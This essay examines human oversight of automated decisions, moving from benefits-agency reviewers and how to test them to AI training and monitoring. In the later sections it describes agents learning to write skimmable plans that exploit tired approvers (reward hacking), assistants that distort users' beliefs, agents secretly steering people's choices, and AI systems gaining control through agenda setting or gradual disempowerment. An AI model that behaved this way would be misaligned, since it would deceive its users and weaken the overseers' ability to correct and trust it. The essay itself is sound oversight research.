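A reviewer may also miss the same difficult cases as the software. Ghanem proposes measuring this by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the software's own mistakes by the miss rate on independently planted ones. Suppose the reviewer misses 30% of planted mistakes but 60% of the software's own, because deposits that look like wages mislead them both, giving a ratio of 2. Based on the planted mistakes alone, the agency would expect her to miss 12 of the software's 40 mistakes in 1,000 cases, but she would miss 24. Ghanem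 reports no experiment, so the size of this effect in real offices is unknown. An agency can reduce the problem by planting mistakes the software has made before.

Small tests are also unreliable. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted mistakes, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. Planting more mistakes gives a better estimate, but it also makes mistakes more common than usual, which may keep her more alert. The extra alertness helps claimants during the test, but it makes the result a poor guide to how well she reviews afterward.

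Test cases with planted mistakes are easy to game. A manager who wants a good score can plant obvious mistakes, and reviewers can warn one another about a test case they recognize, for example by an unusual surname. Ghanem recommends keeping test cases confidential and replacing them regularly. Someone outside the team should also choose them.

### Time, questions and unaided work

Review time is easy to record, and a very short time can prove that no review took place. Cigna's doctors, for example, could not have read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. A long time is much weaker evidence that a review did take place, since a file can stay open while the reviewer does something else.

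An average can also hide how a reviewer divides her time between cases. One reviewer might spend 90 seconds on every case, while another spends 30 seconds on most and 12 minutes on the hardest 9%. Both average about 90 seconds, but only the second has time to read any bank statements. The agency should have someone rate a sample of cases for difficulty and check whether reviewers spend longer on the hard ones. The rater shouldn't rely on the software's risk score, because the hard cases can be the ones it scores wrongly with high confidence.

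Review time can fall for a good reason. In Lijo's mathematical model, a sensible checker spends less time as the system makes fewer mistakes, and stops checking once the effort outweighs the benefit. But she may overestimate the system's accuracy. Lijo told an AI reviewer that 3% of briefs contained a mistake, when 30% did. It looked up about seven fewer of the nine figures than when it knew the true rate, and let a mistake through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none.

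The AI reviewer corrected the mistake every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so a record of what it had opened explained all its misses. A record of which documents people open and what further evidence they request can likewise show whether they look beyond the recommendation, but not how they interpret the evidence. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment could replay every recording and still followed many wrong recommendations.

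Requests for evidence are also easy to produce. A reviewer could send every claimant the same letter asking for six months of payslips, which would look thorough while making honest people wait for their money. It is better to sample her requests and check whether they address a specific doubt about the case and whether the answers ever change her decision. Some good reviewers will make few requests because their files already contain what they need.

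Testing people without the system shows whether they still have the skill the role requires. The agency could do this by scoring a reviewer's assessments of the closed cases she uses for practice. But a good score doesn't show that she uses the skill at work, since she may defer to the system's recommendation as soon as she sees it. So the agency should also test her on similar cases with the recommendations visible and compare the scores.

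A reviewer who is less accurate than the software may still be worth having if she tends to catch its mistakes. An overall accuracy score doesn't show whether she does, so the agency should measure her accuracy separately on cases the software got wrong. It should also supervise the test, because reviewers may secretly use AI or study the rules the night before.

### Whether a refusal lasts and a stop works

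An agency can check whether overrides have any effect by tracking each case for, say, 60 days after the override. This would detect a reject button that does nothing, a supervisor who reverses every override, and software that flags the same claimant again the next morning. The agency should track the claimant's payments rather than the status of the override, because a manager can leave the override on file and stop the payments through a new decision.

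A low survival rate may be proper, since a supervisor should reverse nearly all of team B's overrides. A high rate can mean that reviewers have learned to object only when they know their supervisor will agree. The agency therefore needs to know what share of correct overrides survive and how many objections reviewers never made. Managers can improve the official figure by discouraging objections in conversation, so someone independent should ask reviewers in confidence whether this happens.

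A halt drill is the equivalent test for the authority to halt the whole system. Ghanem suggests measuring how long a halt takes and comparing this with how soon harm would occur. Suppose the software sends its stop orders to the bank at 6 p.m. If a drill takes four hours, a reviewer who discovers a fault at 3 p.m. can't prevent the harm. The drill might also reveal that only one person knows the password, so nobody can halt the system while she is on holiday.

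Staff may stop a system promptly in a drill because they know it is a drill. In a real incident, stopping the system means admitting that something may be wrong and risking blame for a false alarm, so they may hesitate for hours. An agency can also make its results look better by announcing the drill in advance and using its most experienced staff. It would learn more by giving the weekend team symptoms of a fault, such as a sudden rise in stopped payments, and seeing whether anyone decides to act. It must first make sure that claimants will keep receiving money during the test.

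### The objection to watching reviewers

All these tests require employers to monitor their staff, sometimes secretly. A reviewer could reasonably object that the agency has given her an impossible workload and now proposes to time her clicks and plant traps in her queue. Such monitoring may also weaken the ability it measures, as it did among Poland's employment clerks. A reviewer who thinks any file may be a trap could reject correct recommendations to protect herself.

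This is a serious objection to using the test results for discipline, but a weaker one to collecting them. Without testing, a manager can keep claiming that reviewers protect claimants, and the reviewers may take the blame when they fail to. The agency can tell staff that it plants mistakes without saying where, report results by team, and share the answers with participants so they can learn from them. It should also measure its managers, for instance by publishing reviewers' workload next to the share of planted mistakes they catch.

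These protections have limits. In an office with two reviewers, a team result does little to hide how each one performed. If one reviewer approves everything unread despite having enough time, the agency will eventually need to know who it is. Staff also have to trust the agency to keep its promise, which will be hard if it has punished people for overrides. Such an agency could ask an outside body to run the tests and keep the names. Recording every keystroke seems unnecessary, since the agency would learn more about the role from a few dozen planted cases.

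### Diagnosing the benefits office

The agency can combine these tests to examine the four abilities in turn. It makes sense to begin with refusal, because tracing old overrides is cheap, and if none of them took effect, the reviewer could not protect claimants however well she understood their cases. These are invented results for the reviewer with 320 cases a day:

| Ability | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
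| Refusal | Trace 50 correct overrides | 25 claimants kept their money |
| Understanding | Plant 40 mistakes in her ordinary queue | She overrides 2 |
| | Give her 40 similar files, with 12 minutes each and the usual override form | She overrides 16 |
| | Give her another 40, with 12 minutes each and a one-click override | She overrides 32 |
| Revision | Follow 20 successful appeals about family loans | All 20 recover their money and 6 get their records corrected, but the rule stays the same |
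| Accountability | Ask her to explain 16 recent approvals, chosen at random | She can give her own reasons for 2 |

The understanding tests show she has the necessary skill, because she overrides 32 of 40 wrong recommendations when she has time and objecting is easy. The form reduces this to 16, and her ordinary workload reduces it to 2. If she had done badly under the best conditions, the agency could have retested her without the recommendations. A better score would then suggest that she had been deferring to the software, while an equally bad score would suggest she needed training or the files lacked the necessary evidence. The agency should also include files with correct recommendations, to check that the one-click button doesn't lead her to reject everything.

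The agency reverses half of her correct overrides, so in ordinary work she corrects about 2.5% of mistakes. If it replaced the form with one click and stopped reversing her correct overrides, she would correct about 10% without any new staff. Giving reviewers 12 minutes for every case would raise this to 80%, but the agency would need eight reviewers instead of one. It can make the first two changes this month and use these figures to request funding for more reviewers.

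The appeals show that claimants can recover their own money but can't change the rule, and that 14 of the 20 could lose their payments again. More training for the reviewer would not help them. Somebody with authority over the software has to correct the records and the rule.

The reviewer can't explain 14 of her approvals except by repeating the risk rating. The agency should find out whether anyone else can give the reasons for those decisions and reverse them. If nobody can, it should suspend the decisions until someone has read the files. If another official can, that official should answer to the claimants, and the agency should stop recording the reviewer's click as a human check.

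## What happens when people in this position supervise and train AI systems

When someone approves an AI system's work without reading it, the developer may also use that approval to train the next version. The mistake can then affect everyone who uses that version, whereas the benefits reviewer who approves a file unread harms one claimant.

Agency erosion matters to AI alignment researchers because many of their plans for safe AI assume that people can judge what a system does, correct it when it goes wrong and stop it if necessary. These plans can fail if the people involved formally have that role but can't do these things in practice.

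To train an AI assistant, developers have people compare or rate a model's answers, then train a second model, called a preference model, to predict those judgments. The assistant then learns to give answers that the preference model scores highly. Developers now use other methods too, but Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, write that human feedback still plays a central role. If the raters are too tired to notice mistakes, the preference model learns to overlook them too.

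### When a tired approval counts as success

Mitchell and colleagues think this could become a feedback loop. An agent asks a person to approve its plan. She has already answered many requests and the plan reads well, so she approves it quickly. The developer counts her approval as a success, and training makes the agent more likely to write similar plans. Its plans gradually become simpler, more confident and easier to skim. They give her less to examine, so she pays even less attention, and her approvals are again used in training.

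Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, of which 10 are wrong. If it describes each one in detail, the user approves the 90 right ones and two of the wrong ones, or 92. If it writes short, confident summaries, she approves the 90 right ones and eight of the wrong ones, or 98. A system that learns from approvals will therefore learn to write summaries, even though they lead her to approve six more wrong actions. If she then stops reading and approves all 100, wrong actions earn the same reward as right ones, and the system can no longer learn the difference from her approvals.

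This loop can arise without the developer intending it, as long as the developer measures approval but wants correct actions that somebody has properly examined. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns a high score without doing what the developer wanted. Here the system would be exploiting the person's inattention.

The loop is a hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues label it "potential" and don't identify a system that has gone through it. There is evidence for some of its steps. For example, Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session. But that doesn't show that training on approvals from tired reviewers makes an agent's requests easier to approve without careful checking, or that such requests make people still less careful. A developer could test this by training one copy of a model on approvals from rested reviewers and another on approvals from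 the end of long sessions. The developer could then plant mistakes in some requests from each copy, give the requests to new reviewers, and compare how many mistakes they catch in each set.

Other training signals could weaken the loop. If an agent's code fails a test, or the user undoes the change the next day, the developer can penalise the action even though the user approved it. Mitchell and colleagues also note that developers increasingly use AI systems in place of human raters. An AI rater doesn't get tired, but it may have learned its preferences from tired human raters. Using one also removes a chance for people to correct the system.

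Mitchell and colleagues would allow training on approvals only if developers check them against an independent measure of how good the oversight was. In the example, someone could carefully examine a sample of the 100 actions, regardless of what the user clicked, and the developer could reward the correct ones.

### Disempowering conversations that users liked

The closest evidence about ratings comes from Sharma and colleagues. They studied situational disempowerment, in which a person ends up with false beliefs, or with value judgements or actions that don't fit her values.

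Their example is someone deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her into thinking that economic needs should come first, although she cares more about the forest. Or it might draft a public comment for her that misstates her position. Someone an AI can mislead in these ways would supervise it poorly.

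Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They usually couldn't tell what a user's real values were, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicine and much of what the patient knows about the illness, and who could misuse that control but doesn't have to. AI models screened the conversations and rated the potential in each as none, mild, moderate or severe.

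Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, the potential to distort a user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. Claude might, for instance, confirm a user's belief in a government plot against her. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that she had acted against her values in 0.018%. Some users, for example, sent messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it. The true figures are probably higher, since people who regret taking an AI's advice don't always go back and say so.

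In a separate collection of conversations on which users had given feedback, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. They also tested a preference model trained in Anthropic's style to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On artificial prompts, it sometimes preferred the answer with more potential to disempower the user.

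This suggests that human ratings can reward behaviour that leaves people worse off, which is one step of the feedback loop. But these users were not approving an agent's actions, and the study did not measure whether they were tired. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment was also concentrated in personal matters, appearing in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but under 1% of those on software development, where people most often supervise agents.

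The study was observational, so it can't show that Claude changed what anyone believed. A user who thinks her colleagues are spying on her may have thought so for years before asking Claude. People who click thumbs-up may differ from people who don't, and they may like an answer's warmth rather than the part that misleads them. Conversations with moderate or severe potential became more common in the feedback data during 2025, but a change in who gave feedback could explain that. Researchers could test for a causal effect by randomly assigning people to more or less agreeable versions of an assistant and asking about their beliefs and decisions weeks later.

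The measurements are also limited because Claude rated its own maker's conversations and the check on its ratings was lenient. Its ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a model that rated every severe conversation as moderate would pass.

### Counting who can decide

Social choice theory studies how groups such as committees and parliaments make decisions. Its basic question is which procedures can turn individual preferences into a collective ranking of the alternatives (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Arrow's Theorem*, 2014). Moon and Boudreaux of RAND, an American policy research organisation, use this theory in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026) to describe what happens when AI systems join the group.

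Their model is about decisive coalitions, which are groups that get their way whenever all their members agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any member would end this power. In a committee of three that decides by majority, each pair of members is a minimal decisive coalition.

Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their membership. An invented case shows why all three metrics are useful. Three officials, A, B and C, decide by majority, and their agency gradually gives more power to a system, S.

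| Rule for passing a decision | Minimal decisive coalitions | Members in each | Share of places held by people | What the remaining officials can do together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any two of A, B and C agree | AB, AC, BC | 2 | 100% | Pass or block |
| S takes over C's vote | AB, AS, BS | 2 | 67% | Pass or block |
| S and either A or B agree | AS, BS | 2 | 50% | Block only |
| S decides | S | 1 | 0% | Nothing |

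Under the third rule, A and B can block a decision only if they both object, while S can block one alone. The two officials also can't pass anything without S, although they are two of the three participants.

The usefulness of being able to block a proposal depends on what happens if the proposal is blocked. Two careful officials can protect a claimant by refusing to stop her payments. But they need S's approval to restore payments that stopped by mistake, or to switch S off.

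Tracking only the size of the minimal coalitions would reveal no change until the last row, but their membership changes much earlier. Replacing C with S involves two of the pathways that Moon and Boudreaux describe: human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part in decisions, and AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems gain decision-making power.

Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes decisions. This may not be enough. Under the third rule, every decisive coalition includes a person, yet the officials can't remove the system. It would be better to require that people can make certain decisions, including switching off an AI system, without any AI system's agreement.

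The metrics can also miss agency erosion if an auditor applies them only to the official rules. Suppose A and B approve everything S recommends because they have ninety seconds per case. Under the second rule they can still overrule S, and people still hold two-thirds of the places in the minimal coalitions. The auditor would have to look at what the officials can do in practice. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests also tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have and how many tasks a system handles. He and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" that would assess how new AI models affect human decision-making.

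In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. This isn't necessarily sinister, since a five-person committee that requires unanimity also has just one minimal coalition, consisting of all five members. Boudreaux has in mind an end state in which AI systems are in control. He thinks it would be hard to reverse because the systems would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly.

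These reasons are plausible, but a model with an end state doesn't show that society is heading there or that nobody could leave it. A and B can't remove S under the third rule, but a minister who can rewrite the rule might. The loss becomes irreversible only if nobody outside the coalition can change the rules either, or if those who can change them can no longer run the agency without S. Moon and Boudreaux sensibly recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making.

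### Deciding what people get to choose from

The model's remaining pathway is agenda control, in which an AI system has no vote but influences which options reach the people who vote. Suppose the benefits agency's managers ask an AI system for three ways to reduce mistakes about family loans, and all three keep the faulty rule. The managers can debate and vote freely, but the rule will stay unless one of them thinks of abolishing it.

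Agenda control can work without hiding anything. Suppose three managers rank three reforms. The first prefers X to Y to Z, the second Y to Z to X, and the third Z to X to Y. Majorities then prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. If the managers first vote between Y and Z, Y wins and then loses to X. Starting with X and Z makes Y the final winner, and starting with X and Y makes Z the final winner. Whoever sets the order can choose the winner even though every manager votes honestly. This requires majority preferences that form a cycle, whereas leaving out an option can work whatever people prefer.

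Human advisers have always had this kind of power. A minister may have the authority to decide, but the civil servants who prepare her options often determine what she approves. She can ask someone else for advice, though this will help less if all her advisers use the same AI system.

There is some evidence that AI agents can steer the choices of people who work with them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial in which each person worked with an agent that had secret instructions to favour one option. People chose that option 86% of the time. The paper doesn't report how often people would have chosen it anyway, so the figure doesn't measure how much the agents influenced them.

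Boudreaux tries to protect himself by writing down his own ideas before asking an AI for any. Answering first didn't help the physicians in the heart-sound experiment, but they only had to choose between two answers. A manager who has listed her own options can at least see which of them the system left out.

### Losing influence gradually

Some researchers think that societies could lose control to AI through many such changes, without a sudden takeover. Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that this "gradual disempowerment" could happen. According to Sharma and colleagues' summary of the argument, as AI systems become better than people at more kinds of work, they will displace people from the economy, culture and other systems that shape society. People will then have less influence over those systems, which may stop serving human interests.

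Part of the reasoning is that institutions serve people partly because they need them. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes and labour has to keep them reasonably content, and it would have less reason to do so if machines supplied both. Citizens might still vote and officials might still sign decisions without being able to change the outcome, which would be agency erosion. The argument also covers workers who lose their jobs to AI, which goes beyond agency erosion because they no longer have a role in the process.

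Alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a related slow failure in his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*. He argued that machine learning makes it easier to achieve goals we can measure than goals we can't. For example, a police force using AI to reduce reported crimes could succeed by discouraging people from reporting them. People would correct the worst problems at first, but as AI systems took on more of the world's work, people would understand less of what was happening and find it harder to correct.

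A common objection to gradual disempowerment is that it couldn't happen if every AI system reliably did what its user wanted, because people could ask their systems to warn them that they were losing influence and help them keep it. This is a strong objection to the idea that everyone would gradually lose power by accident, but it is weaker when competition causes the loss. Each company may want to keep people in charge but replace them because its rivals have done so, much as each fishing boat may take too many fish although every crew wants the stock to survive. Obedient AI systems might help companies negotiate a limit on replacing people, but they would also obey owners who didn't want one. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether people who no longer contribute to the economy would still have enough political power to protect themselves.

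The main objection to Christiano's account is that bad measures are an old problem and people eventually notice them. Australia's government took four years to stop averaging incomes, and Britain's Parliament took more than twenty to quash the postmasters' convictions, though both errors involved fairly simple calculations. These cases suggest that institutions can recover, but that they may take a long time even when the victims complain loudly. In Christiano's scenario, people would be worse off because they would lose the ability to tell that anything is wrong, but nobody has shown that this will happen.

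Experts don't generally rank this kind of failure first. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to assess 24 risks from AI. The five risks the experts expected to do the most severe harm within five years were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. Two of these, competition and centralised power, could contribute to gradual disempowerment, a slow process that is hard to judge over only five years.

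### Fifty transcripts a week

AI companies already have to supervise more AI work than any group of people could read. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, use "handoff" to mean these companies passing the work of developing AI to AI agents. By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. The companies have handed over less of the decision-making. People still set the broad direction of research and approve major steps such as releasing a model.

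AI also does most of the reviewing. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review. They infer from OpenAI's own reports that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its coding agents' internal runs went forward for review.

Anthropic doesn't publish how many transcripts its agents produce, so the share that people review has to be worked out from other figures. Its AI monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, or about 100,000 a week, so the total must be between 50 and 100 million a week. People review about 50 a week, or at most one in a million.

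These figures are rough. The companies chose what to report and count different things, and Anthropic's cover only its most-used internal platform. They also exclude ordinary checks, such as an engineer reading the code her agent wrote. The report's summary leaves out this qualification and states that people review less than 0.01% of all internal agent activity, which the evidence doesn't support.

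Reading only a tiny share of transcripts isn't alarming in itself, because most of what agents do is presumably harmless. Reading all of them would be impossible, since 50 million transcripts a week at 12 minutes each would require 250,000 full-time reviewers. Picking 50 at random wouldn't help much either. If all 50 were clean, Anthropic could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 6% of its transcripts contained a problem, which could still be three million a week.

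AI has to select what people see, which gives the AI monitors a form of agenda control. Only about one flagged transcript in 2,000 gets through automated filtering to a person, and it comes with an AI-written summary. If the filter discards a serious case, people can't discover it from the transcripts they do see.

It is also unclear how well the human reviewers handle the cases they receive. Apollo has tested both companies' AI monitors by planting problems for them to find, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the people who review what the monitors flag. Anthropic acknowledges that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its summaries and human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting errors to test the whole process, including both the monitors and the people. Apollo might gain business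 from such a requirement, but the proposal is reasonable. American airport screeners already face similar tests with images of fictitious weapons.

Reviewers must also act in time. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The company stopped the run two and a half hours after the review began, so a faster monitor would have made little difference.

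A large incident could take much longer to review. If it produced 5,000 flags and people reviewed 50 a week, they would need 100 weeks. A company would surely speed up in an emergency, but nobody has shown by how much.

Pistillo and colleagues also want each company to list the decisions it will always leave to people, such as starting a large training run or releasing a model. Anthropic is considering human approval for "certain decisions" but hasn't specified which. Even with a list, people could approve whatever an agent proposed, so Pistillo and colleagues would mix flawed proposals in with real ones and measure how many of the flawed ones the approvers reject. The company should also check that its staff can decide to shut down its agents without waiting for an AI system to propose it, and know how to continue the work afterwards.
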